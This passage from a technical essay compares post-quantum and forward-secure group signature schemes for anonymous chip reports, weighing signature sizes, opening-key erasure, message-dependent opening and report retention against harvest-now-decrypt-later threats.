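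Gordon and colleagues designed the first lattice group signature in 2010. According to Tran and colleagues, its signatures grew in proportion to the number of members. Lyubashevsky and colleagues put the signature size of early schemes at around 50 MB. At that size, the example archive of 1.826 billion reports would take up 91 petabytes.

Lattice-based group signatures fell below a megabyte in 2018. *Floppy-Sized Group Signatures from Lattices* (Boschini, Camenisch and Neven, 2018) describes a scheme with 910 kB signatures for a group of $2^{25}$ members, about 34 million. Del Pino and colleagues (2018) reached about 580 KB, with signing and verification times that don't depend on the size of the group.

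Much better zero-knowledge proofs appeared from 2019 onwards. One scheme used them to cut signatures to about 60 KB for groups of up to 1,024 members, but signing, verifying and opening all take longer with each added member. Lyubashevsky and colleagues call this prohibitive as the group approaches $2^{20}$ members, the size of the example fleet. Dividing the fleet into a thousand groups would solve the problem, but it would also narrow the source of each report to about a thousand chips.

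The 2021 scheme of Lyubashevsky and colleagues has signatures of about 200 KB for any group size. Much of that is the answer $z$, which has more than 15,000 numbers with their sample parameters. They also found a way to shrink the largest part of the public key from more than 1.7 MB to 216 KB.

Progress since then has been slower for full group signatures. In 2025, Tran and colleagues still put state-of-the-art signatures at a few hundred kilobytes for a million members. *DGMT*, by Fadavi, Karati and colleagues, lists one scheme with 134 KB signatures for about two million members, but its groups have fixed membership.

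In *Lattice Group Signatures, Revisited*, Delhom, Fouque and colleagues (2026) try to remove the bottleneck by changing the outline. Because zero-knowledge proofs are inefficient in lattice schemes, their proof hides as few values as possible, instead of hiding a certificate, a signature and a ciphertext together. Each member's key is a "delegated lattice basis", a trapdoor that the issuer derives from its own. The scheme meets Bellare and colleagues' definitions of anonymity and traceability and relies only on standard lattice assumptions. It is also limited to fixed groups, so a manufacturer that sells new chips every month would have to extend it or start new groups.

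DAA signatures have shrunk more, from a rough estimate of 2 MB for the 2019 lattice DAA framework to 38 KB in the scheme by Chen and colleagues. Their scheme splits the proof between the security chip and its host computer, which doesn't learn the chip's key and can't sign without the chip. This might suit a GPU with a small security controller. The 38 KB figure isn't directly comparable with the 200 KB one, because DAA has no opening authority, so its signatures don't need to contain an encrypted identity.

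EPID also has a lattice version. A chip using EPID must prove that it made none of the signatures on a blocklist, and in some earlier post-quantum versions, the secret data in that proof grew with the length of the list. *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation* (Jeudy and Sanders, 2026) improves performance by taking most elements out of the zero-knowledge proof and revealing them. Jeudy and Sanders prove that this is secure under well-understood lattice assumptions, but the revealed elements also go into the archive, where only those assumptions protect them.

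### Finding one chip's reports, or only some messages

A regulator who suspects one chip shouldn't have to open everyone's reports to find that chip's. The traceable signatures of Tran and colleagues allow this. Each report contains a fresh random matrix $M$ and a tag

$$t = Mx + e,$$

where $x$ is a secret tracing key that belongs to the chip. The tag is a set of LWE samples. Someone to whom the authority has given $x$ computes $t - Mx$ and checks whether the result is small. In the toy numbers, a report with $M = (4, 9)$ and $t = 7$ fits the chip with $x = (3, 7)$, because the difference is 1. With enough rows, no other chip's key would fit by accident.

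The tag plays the same role as the pair $B$ and $B^f$ in DAA and has the same weakness. Anyone who obtains $x$, whether by solving LWE or by extracting it from the chip, can find all of that chip's old reports. A plain lattice group signature has no such tag, and its anonymity holds even against someone who has every chip's signing key.

Message-dependent opening, which Tran and colleagues describe, also has lattice versions. It lets the authority open a signature on a given message only with the help of a second party. For chips, a court could release a token for reports that name a forbidden firmware version, and the authority could not open the rest. *PLATRS* (2026) has another safeguard, a public check of every opening, so that an opener can't accuse a member without evidence. These safeguards restrain the authority, but they don't stop somebody who can solve LWE.

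### Group signatures from hash functions

Fadavi, Azimi and colleagues (2026), in *DGSP*, avoid lattices entirely and build a group signature from "only symmetric encryption and hash functions". The scheme has a single manager and no zero-knowledge proofs:

1. The chip creates a batch of one-time keys, each of which can sign a single message, and sends the public halves to the manager.
2. The manager certifies each key with SPHINCS+, a hash-based signature scheme that NIST has standardised. It adds a tag, which is the chip's number and a counter encrypted with the cipher AES.
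3. To make a report, the chip signs with an unused key and attaches the certificate. The verifier checks both.
4. To open a report, the manager decrypts the tag.

The counter makes every tag different, so reports from the same chip look unrelated to anyone without the AES key.

*DGSP* (2026), the code's documentation, reports timings on one core of a 2.2 GHz laptop processor. With 256-bit security parameters, signing takes 1.4 milliseconds, verification 1.8 to 2.8, and opening 0.7. These times hardly change when the group grows from a thousand members to 34 million. Certification is slower, at 61 milliseconds per key with the faster version of SPHINCS+ and 583 with the more compact one. To certify keys for a million reports a day, the manager would need one such core with the faster version and seven with the more compact one.

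The smallest signatures take 8,464 bytes and the largest 52,080. A chip that sends one report a day needs 1,826 certificates for five years. A whole signature takes 32,016 bytes in the compact 256-bit version, so the certificates would occupy less than 60 MB, and the manufacturer could in principle load them all at the factory.

### What the DGSP manager can do

In DGSP, one manager holds both the issuing and opening roles, which the extended model of Bellare and colleagues separates. Whoever certifies the keys knows which chip requested each one and can trace every report from a log of those requests alone, without the AES key.

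That log is a join record with one line per report instead of one per chip. The manager doesn't have to keep it, but outsiders can't check whether it does. An eavesdropper who recorded the encrypted requests might also be able to decrypt them later, unless the manufacturer loaded the certificates at the factory.

A dishonest DGSP manager may be able to frame a chip. In the published code, the manager computes each member's identifier, so it appears able to create its own one-time key, certify it in a chip's name and sign a report with it. DGSP includes a commitment that lets anyone check an opening, but in this case the check would confirm that the report belongs to that chip. *Quantum-Seeded Distributed Post-Quantum Group Signatures for 5G V2X Communications* (2026), which adapts the scheme for vehicles, concludes that the manager cannot frame an innocent user. This seems right only for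 signatures that an honest chip made.

Sphinx-in-the-Head (SiTH), another hash-based scheme, separates the issuer from the tracer, and neither can sign in a member's name. This requires a zero-knowledge proof, and signatures are 851 KB for a group of a million members. An extended version of the DGSP paper by Fadavi, Azimi and colleagues (2025) describes SiTH's opening algorithm as highly inefficient.

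A trusted manager makes smaller signatures possible. DGMT, a predecessor of DGSP, has signatures of 5.75 KB but supports at most 32,768 members, so the example fleet would need 31 groups. *HHGS* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps signatures below 8 KB and raises the total number of signatures to about $2^{60}$, far more than the 1.826 billion the fleet needs.

DGSP does protect old reports well if somebody seizes a chip. Fadavi and colleagues prove forward anonymity, which means that a chip's stolen secrets don't reveal its earlier signatures. The one-time keys are unrelated to each other, and the chip should erase each after use. By contrast, whoever controls a DAA chip can make it regenerate its old pseudonyms.

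A future attacker without the manager's secrets could search for the AES key, and would recognise it because wrong keys turn the tags into numbers that no chip has. Anonymity is therefore computational here as well. The best known quantum method for this search, Grover's algorithm, needs about $2^{64}$ steps for a 128-bit key and $2^{128}$ for a 256-bit key. For reports that somebody may keep for decades, the 256-bit version is worth its larger signatures.

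### Storage for the example archive

The table multiplies each signature size by 1.826 billion. It leaves out the reports' contents, and counts a kilobyte as 1,000 bytes.

| Scheme | Signature | Archive | Who can open reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing-based group signature of 2004 | 192 bytes | 0.35 TB | separate authority |
| DGMT, in 31 groups | 5.75 KB | 10 TB | the manager that issues keys |
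| DGSP, smallest | 8.5 KB | 15 TB | the manager that issues keys |
| DGSP, compact 256-bit version | 32 KB | 58 TB | the manager that issues keys |
| Lattice DAA (Chen and colleagues) | 38 KB | 69 TB | nobody |
| Lattice group signature (Lyubashevsky and colleagues) | 200 KB | 365 TB | separate authority |
| SiTH | 851 KB | 1,554 TB | separate tracer |

An archive of 365 terabytes fits on sixteen 24-terabyte hard disks, and each chip would send only 200 KB a day. Size alone is therefore a poor reason to keep pairing-based signatures in a data centre, though it may matter for other devices. The archive is also small enough for an attacker to copy.

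### How much confidence lattices deserve

On 10 April 2024, Yilei Chen, a cryptographer at Tsinghua University, published a quantum algorithm that he claimed could solve LWE in polynomial time for certain parameters. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in its ninth step. Eight days after publication, Chen confirmed the error, wrote that he didn't know how to fix it and withdrew the claim.

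Even if the algorithm had been correct, it would not have broken the encryption that most organisations are adopting. It needed a modulus larger than the errors by a factor of at least roughly the square of the dimension. Kyber, the lattice encryption scheme that NIST has since standardised as ML-KEM, has a modulus of 3,329 and a dimension of up to 1,024, whose square is about a million.

Lattice group signatures would not have had that margin. The 2021 scheme's sample parameters use a modulus of about $2^{64}$, or $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, and a dimension of 3,072, whose square is only about nine million. Designers raise the dimension to offset the large modulus against known attacks, but this would not have stopped a polynomial-time algorithm of the kind Chen described. The comparison is rough, since such an algorithm can still be too slow in practice, but it suggests that NIST's standardisation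 of lattice schemes is weaker support for a group signature than for ordinary encryption.

Attacks that run on ordinary computers have improved in small steps. In 2025 Kévin Carrier and colleagues presented an attack that puts the three versions of Kyber between 3.5 and 12.3 bits below the security levels NIST required. A 2016 result reduced the security of pairing curves by about 28 bits. Neither result exposed any archive, and a designer who expects reports to last for decades can choose parameters with 50 or 100 bits of security to spare.

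NIST has hedged against a break of lattice cryptography. In August 2024, four months after Chen's withdrawal, it published a hash-based signature standard along with lattice standards for encryption and signatures. In March 2025 it selected HQC, an encryption scheme based on error-correcting codes, as a backup in case someone breaks ML-KEM. SIKE, an encryption scheme built on maps between elliptic curves, shows why a backup is sensible. NIST was still considering it in 2022 when two researchers broke it in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary computer.

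A scheme can also fail even if the assumption behind it holds. Tran and colleagues examined an earlier lattice design for traceable signatures and found that every signature by the same user contained the same tag, so any verifier could have linked them immediately. An organisation that rushed to deploy such a scheme to prepare for quantum computers would have ended up with less anonymity than before.

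Lattice group signatures also have a shorter record of use than ML-KEM. *Lattice-Based Group Signatures in the Standard Model, Revisited* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the best schemes as only "nearly practical", and their security proofs treat the hash function as if it were perfectly random. Schemes without this idealisation are much less satisfactory. DGSP's proof doesn't need this idealisation, and AES and standard hash functions have withstood decades of attacks. The hash-based route therefore seems mathematically safer, but the manager is its weakness.

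### Encrypting the identity under two assumptions

Designers who don't fully trust LWE can encrypt the chip's number so that an attacker has to break two different schemes to read it. Encrypting the number separately with each scheme would be less secure than using one, because breaking either would reveal it.

The chip has to split the number first. Suppose it is 4321 and all arithmetic is modulo 10,000. The chip picks a random number, say 7905, and calculates $4321 - 7905 = 6416$. It encrypts 7905 with a lattice scheme and 6416 with the other scheme. An attacker who breaks only the lattice scheme learns 7905, which is equally likely for every chip. The opening authority decrypts both parts and adds them to recover 4321.

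The second scheme should fail for different reasons from the first. A pairing-based scheme would help if somebody solved LWE on ordinary computers before anyone built a large quantum computer. Once one existed, the archive would depend on the lattice scheme alone. A code-based scheme would be a better partner for reports that have to stay anonymous for decades, since no fast quantum attack on it is known. Code-based group signatures already exist, and Tran and colleagues report a signature size of roughly half a megabyte for a group of a billion members.

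The split also requires the chip to prove that the two parts add up to its certified number, and this proof must not depend on LWE to keep the number secret. In the scheme of Lyubashevsky and colleagues, the commitment inside the proof is a lattice ciphertext containing $m$, so anyone who solved LWE could read $m$ there without breaking the second encryption. The chip would need a commitment that hides $m$ even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. Such commitments exist, but they would make a lattice proof larger.

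Different organizations could also hold the two decryption keys, so that a thief would have to steal from both. This addresses key theft as well as the risk that someone solves a mathematical problem the encryption relies on.

### Pairing-based membership with lattice encryption

A mixed design would keep the plain BBS proof, with its everlasting anonymity, and add the chip's identity encrypted with a lattice scheme. Once discrete logarithms became easy to compute, an attacker could forge new reports, but the anonymity of old ones would still rest on the hardness of LWE. Chairattana-Apirom and colleagues accepted the same tradeoff for their tokens, but in this design an authority could open every report.

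The difficulty lies in proving that the number in the lattice ciphertext is the same as the one in the BBS credential. The two parts use different arithmetic. BBS exponents are numbers modulo a 255-bit prime, whereas the lattice equations hold modulo a much smaller $q$. In the toy table, the third sample satisfies $6 \cdot 3 + 15 \cdot 7 = 8$ modulo 23. As an ordinary equation, this is

$$6 \cdot 3 + 15 \cdot 7 = 8 + 5 \cdot 23.$$

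To prove it with BBS-style arithmetic, the chip has to commit to both the extra 5 and the secret numbers, and prove that all of them are small. Otherwise a cheating chip could pick huge values that wrap around the 255-bit prime and make a false equation look true. A ciphertext of the size used in ML-KEM involves almost 1,800 small random numbers, and each needs such a range proof.

Modern proof systems can combine these range proofs into one short proof. In 2019 Rafael del Pino, Vadim Lyubashevsky and Gregor Seiler showed that a discrete-logarithm proof of about 1.25 KB can establish that a lattice ciphertext is well formed. Adding a BBS proof of about 300 bytes and an ML-KEM-sized ciphertext of about 1.5 KB to this proof suggests a signature of roughly 3 KB and an archive of 5.5 terabytes, though these figures are not measurements of a working scheme. The chip would also have to do thousands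 of exponentiations per report.

It is unclear whether anyone has combined these parts in one scheme. *DGMT* and *Traceable Signatures from Lattices* both give overviews of post-quantum group signatures and include no such scheme, but they would probably leave it out even if it existed, because a scheme that a quantum computer can forge doesn't count as post-quantum.

In a mixed design, the authority would also have to stop using the old opening key, and preferably destroy it, before quantum computers could forge the proofs. Otherwise, an attacker could take the ciphertext from an old report, attach it to a new message about forbidden firmware, and forge the accompanying proof. If the authority opened this apparent violation and announced the culprit, it would reveal the source of the old report without anyone solving LWE.

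## Opening keys that lose the power to open old reports

An authority that uses one opening key for the life of a fleet can open every report the fleet has sent, and so can anyone who steals the key. In forward-secure opening, the authority divides time into epochs, such as months, and changes its secret key each epoch so that a stolen key cannot open reports from earlier epochs. If a thief copied the key in the 40th month of the example archive, they could not use it to open the reports from the first 39 months, which make up about 1.19 billion of the 1.826 billion reports.

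*A Forward-Secure Public-Key Encryption Scheme* (Canetti, Halevi and Katz, first presented in 2003) defines this property for ordinary encryption. In its security game, the attacker has the public key and may break in once to get the secret key for some epoch $i$. The attacker also chooses two messages and an earlier epoch $j$, receives one of the messages encrypted for epoch $j$, and has to tell which it is. The scheme is forward-secure if no polynomial-time attacker does noticeably better than guessing.

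To apply this to chip reports, one can replace the two messages with two chips' member numbers and give the attacker every chip's signing key, as Bellare and colleagues do in their anonymity game.

The definition doesn't protect epoch $i$ or later epochs. If the current key is the authority's only secret, a thief can update it as the authority does, so a theft that nobody notices for a year exposes a year of new reports.

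### What "forward-secure group signatures" protect

Forward-secure group signatures address a different problem, the theft of a member's signing key. *Practical Forward Secure Group Signature Schemes* (Song, 2001) presented the first of them. If an attacker steals a signing key in an ordinary scheme, verifiers can't tell the attacker's signatures from the member's own, so every signature they have already collected becomes doubtful. Song's schemes limit the damage by changing members' keys every period.

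One of her schemes does this by squaring. Part of each member's key is a number modulo $n$, where $n$ is the product of two large secret primes, and the member squares this number at the start of each period. With $n = 77$, the values might be 4, 16, 25 and 9. A thief who steals 25 can compute 9, but would have to take a square root modulo 77 to get back to 16. For a large $n$, this is infeasible without knowing the two primes.

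Evolving keys also make it harder to disown a signature. *Forward-Secure Group Signatures from Lattices* (Ling, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) describes a member who secretly posts her own signing key online and then claims it was stolen. The owner of a chip that had reported forbidden firmware might do the same. If signing keys evolve, the owner can't use this excuse for reports signed before the supposed theft.

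In both schemes, the opening key still works on old signatures. Song's group manager can open signatures from any period. The scheme of Ling and colleagues gives the tracing manager a key at set-up and changes only members' keys after that. Anyone who stole the opening key of either scheme could open its whole archive.

*Efficient Dynamic Group Signatures with Forward Security* (Mohammadali and AlTawy, 2026) uses "forward security" differently, for a guarantee that new members can't sign for periods before they joined. A buyer of a "forward-secure" scheme therefore needs to ask whose key changes and what the change prevents.

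### A new key pair for each epoch

The simplest way to make opening forward-secure is to create a separate opening key pair for each epoch. Chips encrypt their member numbers under the current month's public key, and the authority destroys the matching secret key on a fixed date.

Canetti and colleagues describe a version of this that they call "trivial", in which the authority creates all $N$ key pairs at the start, publishes the public keys and erases the secret keys one by one. They object that the keys take up $N$ times as much space, but with monthly epochs the extra space is small. A fleet that reported for ten years would need 120 key pairs. With the pairing-based signatures of Boneh and colleagues, the public values $u$, $v$ and $h$ take about 64 bytes a month, or less than 8 KB in total. Lattice keys are larger, but even at 216 KB each, 120 of them would take only 26 MB.

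The authority could also create each month's key pair only when that month begins, so a thief would find no keys for future months. But the chips would have to fetch a new public key every month and check the authority's signature on it, because a chip that accepted an impostor's key would encrypt its identity to the impostor.

Investigators need time to work, so the authority would probably keep each secret key for a while after its month ends. If it kept each key for three more months, it would hold at most four at once, and a thief could open about 122 million reports instead of 1.826 billion.

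### One public key and a tree of secret keys

A single public key for all epochs is more convenient if epochs are very short or if chips can't easily fetch new keys. Ross Anderson asked in 1997 whether forward-secure encryption could work this way, and Canetti and colleagues gave the first non-trivial construction.

The secret keys form a binary tree. Anyone with a node's key can compute the keys of the two nodes below it, but not the key of the node above. To encrypt for a node, a sender needs only the public key and the node's name.

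With eight epochs, the leaves of the tree are numbered 000 to 111. The authority uses the root to derive the keys it will need, then erases the root. After that, it holds only the current leaf's key and the keys needed to derive later leaves.

| Epoch | Keys the authority holds | Epochs a thief could open |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000, 001, 01, 1 | 000 to 111 |
| 001 | 001, 01, 1 | 001 to 111 |
| 010 | 010, 011, 1 | 010 to 111 |
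| 011 | 011, 1 | 011 to 111 |
| 100 | 100, 101, 11 | 100 to 111 |
| 101 | 101, 11 | 101 to 111 |
| 110 | 110, 111 | 110 and 111 |
| 111 | 111 | 111 |

In epoch 011, the authority holds the keys for leaf 011 and node 1. To move to epoch 100, it uses node 1 to derive nodes 10 and 11, then uses node 10 to derive leaves 100 and 101. It keeps 100, 101 and 11, and erases 011, 1 and 10. If it forgot to erase node 1, a thief who broke in during epoch 111 could derive leaf 100 again and open the reports from epoch 100.

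A tree with 128 leaves would cover 120 months, and the authority would never hold more than eight keys. Canetti and colleagues instead assign an epoch to every node, including the root, and visit each node before the ones below it. A tree with one level fewer then covers 127 epochs, and each update takes at most one derivation.

Their scheme uses a pairing $e$ on an elliptic curve. In the notation they use, $\alpha P$ means the point $P$ added to itself $\alpha$ times. The public key contains $P$, $Q = \alpha P$ and a function $H$ that turns node names into points. The root's secret key is $S_{\text{root}} = \alpha H(\text{root})$. To get from a node $w$ to its left child $w0$, the authority picks a random number $\rho$ and computes

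$$R_w = \rho P, \qquad S_{w0} = S_w + \rho H(w0).$$

The child's key includes $R_w$ and $S_{w0}$. To recover the parent's $S_w$, a thief would have to subtract $\rho H(w0)$ from $S_{w0}$, but the thief knows only $\rho P$ and $H(w0)$. Computing $\rho H(w0)$ from these is a Diffie–Hellman problem, which is infeasible as long as discrete logarithms and related problems stay hard.

A ciphertext includes an extra point for every level of the tree, so with 128 leaves it has nine elements, compared with three in the scheme of Boneh and colleagues. The security proof is weaker by a factor of $N$, or about 7 bits for 120 epochs, because it relies on guessing in advance which epoch the attacker will choose. The basic scheme also assumes that the attacker can't request decryptions, whereas the anonymity game for group signatures lets the attacker request openings. Canetti and colleagues sketch stronger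 versions that allow such requests.

### What the chip proves about the epoch

Each report has to state its epoch openly so the verifier and the authority know which key applies. The chip proves that it has a valid credential and that it encrypted the member number in that credential for the stated epoch. Ling and colleagues similarly have members prove that their signing keys belong to the right period. The member's identity stays hidden, but the period is public, which makes the proof simpler.

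With separate monthly keys, the verifier only has to check the proof against that month's public key, but with the tree, the chip also has to show that it used the same random number $\gamma$ throughout the ciphertext. For example, the ciphertext for epoch 011 contains $\gamma P$, $\gamma H(0)$, $\gamma H(01)$ and $\gamma H(011)$. If one of these were wrong, the authority could not decrypt the chip's number.

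The proof can't show that the stated epoch is the current one. A dishonest owner might label a report with a closed epoch, whose key no longer exists, so that nobody could trace it. The verifier therefore has to check the label against its own clock and reject any report labeled with an old epoch.

A report labeled with a future date endangers an honest owner because the authority can open it for longer. If a verifier could set a chip's clock forward to 2036, the authority could open the resulting report until it erased the key for 2036. A chip that uses the tree therefore needs a clock that verifiers can't change. The attack fails if the authority instead creates a new key pair every month, because the key for 2036 doesn't exist yet.

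### A second party that releases tokens

Message-dependent opening is another way to limit the authority. Yusuke Sakai and colleagues proposed it in 2012, and Emura, Hanaoka and colleagues published the full version in 2019 as *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening*. A second party, the admitter, can issue a token for a particular message. With this token and its own key, the opener can open all signatures on that message but no others. The admitter can't open anything alone.

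In one of their examples, drivers sign the current date when they enter a car park. If a murder happens there, the admitter releases the token for that date, and the opener uses it to find out who was present. Chips could sign their epoch the same way, but one day's token would expose all million of that day's reports, most of them from innocent owners.

Signing the date together with the firmware version would be more precise. If 300 chips ran a suspicious version, the token would expose only their 300 reports. The designer would have to exclude the nonce from what the token covers, because the nonce differs in each report and every report would otherwise need its own token.

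An alternative is to split the opening key among several parties. Libert and Joye point out in *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening in the Standard Model* that these parties would have to run a joint protocol for every signature they open. An admitter who has issued a token doesn't have to help again, even if the token covers a million signatures.

But tokens don't expire by themselves. The admitter's master secret can produce a token for any past date, so a thief with both this secret and the opener's key could open the whole archive. Emura and colleagues mention that the admitter can erase its master secret when it has no more tokens to issue, and that the opener can still use its existing tokens afterward.

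This suggests a way to combine tokens with expiry. The admitter could create all 1,826 daily tokens for the example archive at the start, erase its master secret, and then destroy each token after a fixed time. The combination is an extrapolation, but it closely resembles Anderson's proposal, described by Canetti and colleagues, to build forward-secure encryption from identity-based encryption. In identity-based encryption, any name, such as "month 17", can serve as a public key. Emura and colleagues prove that any scheme with message-dependent opening can be turned into identity-based encryption.

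The storage needed depends on the scheme. Emura and colleagues' most compact signatures are 3,636 bits each, so the example archive would take 0.83 terabytes, but they offer only 80-bit security. Libert and Joye's signatures offer 128-bit security and are 68 KB each for a group of a million members, so the archive would take 124 terabytes. Their proof doesn't rely on an idealised hash function. Both schemes use pairings, so a quantum computer could recover the opener's and admitter's secrets from public values.

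### Keys that survive erasure

The authority can't prove to outsiders that it has destroyed a key. An auditor can watch an operator wipe a storage device, but can't rule out that somebody copied the key earlier. The authority may also have a reason to keep a copy. Canetti and colleagues note that users of forward-secure e-mail who want to reread old messages must store the initial secret key on a secure device. An authority that did this in case it needed old evidence could still open every report, and so could anyone who found the device.

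Backups can have the same effect by accident. A backup from epoch 010 of the tree contains the key for node 1, so anyone who holds it can open every report from epoch 010 onwards, even if the authority later erases all its working keys on time. If the authority instead creates a new key pair every month, a backup exposes only the keys that existed on the day it was made. This seems a good reason to prefer monthly key pairs to the tree, even though they take more space.

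Splitting the key among several organisations helps only if enough of them erase their shares. Suppose any three of five organisations can open reports together. An epoch closes once three have erased their shares, because the remaining two cannot open anything. An old share is useless on its own, so its holder could easily forget it on a retired server, and a thief who stole it and two others could open the old reports.

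Software that erases keys on schedule also depends on its clock. In *Forward-Secure Signatures in Untrusted Update Environments*, Libert, Quisquater and Yung (2007) warn that attackers may delay a computer's clock and so obtain a key that should already have been erased. They discuss signing keys, but the same attack could work on an authority's server.

They address this by encrypting the key under a second secret, which may come from a password. The software can update the encrypted key without the second secret, which the user needs only for signing. An opening authority could similarly keep its second secret offline until it had to open a report.

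The tree seems suited to this because each update only adds a point to the key. If the server stores $S_w + B$, where $B$ is a secret point kept elsewhere, it can add $\rho H(w0)$ to get the child's key, still hidden by $B$. A thief who copied the server's keys would also need $B$ to open a report.

Libert and colleagues also include a check that a new key is correctly formed before the software erases the old one. Without this check, a faulty update could leave an authority unable to open any reports.

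### Cases discovered too late

Successful erasure also hinders legitimate investigations. Suppose the authority destroys each key after three months, and in 2031 a whistleblower reveals that a firmware version approved in 2029 concealed a forbidden workload. The reports from 2029 still show that some chips ran this version, but nobody can find out which ones.

The authority can open suspicious reports before their epoch closes and keep the results. With the signatures of Boneh and colleagues, it can also delay learning the identity by storing the report's mask, $h^{a+b}$, which opens only that report. Neither method helps if a report becomes suspicious only after the authority has destroyed the key.

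A court might order the authority to keep a key longer because of a pending case. With monthly epochs, the key would also open about 30 million reports that might be unrelated to the case. Daily epochs would reduce this to about a million. Storing the masks of the disputed reports would do less harm, provided the court knew which reports it needed before the key expired.

### Computing the keys instead of stealing them

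Erasure doesn't stop an attacker who can compute discrete logarithms, because the attacker can recover the secret keys from the public keys, which still exist. The pairing-based tree is especially vulnerable because its public key contains $P$ and $Q = \alpha P$, so one logarithm gives $\alpha$ and therefore the root secret, $\alpha H(\text{root})$.

The attacker doesn't even need to derive the keys of the lower nodes. In every ciphertext, whatever its epoch, the value that hides the message is

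$$e(Q, H(\text{root}))^\gamma = e(\gamma P, \alpha H(\text{root})).$$

The ciphertext contains $\gamma P$, so the attacker can compute the right-hand side and remove the mask. The attacker therefore needs only one logarithm to open all epochs, whereas recovering an ordinary opening key in the scheme of Boneh and colleagues takes two.

Separate monthly keys make an attacker do more work. Breaking each key takes two logarithms, so opening ten years of reports takes 240. The table uses the times from IonQ's trapped-ion design and Google's faster superconducting one, and assumes that every attempt succeeds.

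| Opening keys | Logarithms | At 25.7 days each | At 18 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing-based tree, all epochs | 1 | 26 days | 18 minutes |
| One ordinary key pair, all epochs | 2 | 51 days | 36 minutes |
| 120 monthly key pairs | 240 | 17 years | 3 days |

Allowing for failed attempts would raise the 17 years to an average of about 27, and pairing curves would probably take somewhat longer.

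Monthly keys would therefore delay the opening of a complete archive by years if only slow quantum computers existed, but by only days once fast ones existed. They would delay the opening of any single month much less, because an attacker interested in March 2029 could compute that month's two logarithms first, in 51 days on the slow machine.

An advance in classical algorithms could also remove the delay. If all 120 keys used the same curve, an attacker with the number field sieve could reuse most of the work, so finding 240 logarithms might not be much harder than finding two.

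### Opening keys based on lattices

Lattice encryption would protect the opening keys from known quantum attacks. A designer could start with the 200 KB group signature of Lyubashevsky and colleagues and give it a new opening key every month. The chips could keep their certificates, because the issuer's key would stay the same.

Each month's key should also have its own random matrix $A_0$. If all months shared one matrix, an attacker could do much of the heavy computation on it once and reuse the results against every month's key. A new matrix takes almost no space to publish, since everyone can generate it from a short random seed.

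The tree can also use lattices. Canetti and colleagues prove that any secure encryption scheme with the right tree structure gives forward-secure encryption, so a designer can replace the pairing-based tree and keep the rest. Bonsai trees, a lattice method that David Cash and colleagues introduced in 2010, let the holder of a node's key derive the keys below it but not those above. Ling and colleagues use this method to update members' signing keys. It should also work for the opening key, but would make the ciphertexts larger and the chip's proof more complicated. Ling and colleagues already describe their scheme as "not being truly practical".

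Message-dependent opening could also use lattices. Emura and colleagues report that Benoît Libert, Fabrice Mouhartem and Khoa Nguyen proved such a scheme secure under the SIS and LWE assumptions, with signatures that grow with the logarithm of the number of members. If the admitter prepared a token for each epoch, erased the master secret, and then destroyed the tokens on schedule, opening would be forward-secure without relying on discrete logarithms.

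Separate lattice keys seem the best choice for monthly epochs because they need no tree and a leaked backup exposes only a few months. But anyone who found an efficient way to solve LWE could recover all 120 secret keys from the public ones, even if the authority had erased every copy.

The hash-based scheme DGSP has no public opening key from which an attacker could compute the secret one. Its manager could use a new AES key for each month's certificates and destroy each key on schedule, but the manager would also have to destroy its log of certificate requests.

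## How long to keep reports, and in what form

Deleting old reports protects their anonymity no matter which keys leak, and even if an attacker can compute an opening key that was erased. Deletion relies on no mathematical assumption and can be used with any signature scheme, but it works only if everyone who has a copy deletes it. It also destroys evidence that a regulator, a treaty partner or the chip's owner may need later.

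### The argument for deletion

The argument has two premises:

1. Nobody can unmask a report without a copy of it.
2. After the retention period, nobody has a copy.

If both are true, no later advance in mathematics, quantum computer or stolen key can unmask the report.

The first premise, that an attacker needs a copy of the report, holds for all the attacks described so far. Even an attacker who computes the opening key from the public key needs stored reports to open. But a fragment of a report can be enough. In the group signature of Boneh and colleagues, such an attacker can identify the chip's credential from the three values $T_1$, $T_2$ and $T_3$, which take up about 64 bytes. If a verifier deletes its reports but leaves these values in a debugging log, the attacker can still identify the credential.

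Deletion also has to come before the attack. If someone opens a report in its first week and writes down the name, they will still have it after the report is deleted in the thirteenth week.

The second premise is much harder to satisfy, because copies can survive in backups or be kept by a dishonest verifier or by outsiders who recorded the reports in transit.

### Backups and secret copies

Suppose a verifier deletes reports after 90 days, but makes a backup every month and keeps each one for a year. Each backup includes reports up to 90 days old, so a copy of almost every report survives for more than a year, and the oldest reports reach 455 days. The verifier has to either delete backups on the same schedule as the main storage or encrypt the reports and destroy the key.

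A verifier may also keep copies on purpose. The example archive's pairing-based signatures take up 351 gigabytes, which would fit on a portable drive. Inspectors can check that a verifier's main system deletes reports on time, but they can't rule out a copy on such a drive. If the verifier is a rival state's agency, the chips' owners should probably assume that it keeps everything.

One partial remedy is to check reports inside a trusted execution environment that releases only the result. The environment could attest to the chips' owners that its software discards every signature after checking it. This is an extrapolation from how such environments are used for other data. The operator or an outsider on the network could still record the encrypted reports as they arrive and wait for a way to decrypt them.

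### Recording in transit

Intelligence agencies can copy internet traffic from fibre-optic cables without leaving a trace, store it, and decrypt it once they have a quantum computer. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza et al., 2026) estimates what the storage would cost. At commercial cloud prices of $12.16 per terabyte a year, keeping 1% of one year's global internet traffic would cost about $1.1 billion annually, and keeping all of it would cost $107 billion. An agency with its own tape library would pay much less, since tape costs a one-time $5.25 or so per terabyte and lasts over 50 years. The estimates leave out the cost of intercepting the traffic, which Blanco-Romero and colleagues call a substantial obstacle.

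Chip reports would be a tiny part of this. Suppose each chip opens a connection once a day with TLS 1.3, the current standard for encrypted web traffic, and sends one kilobyte. The messages that set up the connection add about 2.2 kilobytes, which the spy has to keep because the decryption keys depend on them. Storing all 1.826 billion connections would then take 5.8 terabytes and cost about $71 a year. With 200-kilobyte lattice signatures, it would cost about $4,500 a year, so large signatures don't deter recording either. The spy could also easily find the right traffic if the verifier used its own network address.

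Decryption takes the most resources, because TLS 1.3 creates a new key for each connection and the attacker has to compute a discrete logarithm for each one. To test the steps after that computation, Blanco-Romero and colleagues modified the encryption software to save the secret numbers that a quantum computer would find. They used these numbers and the recorded traffic to rebuild the session keys, and decrypted the data in every case.

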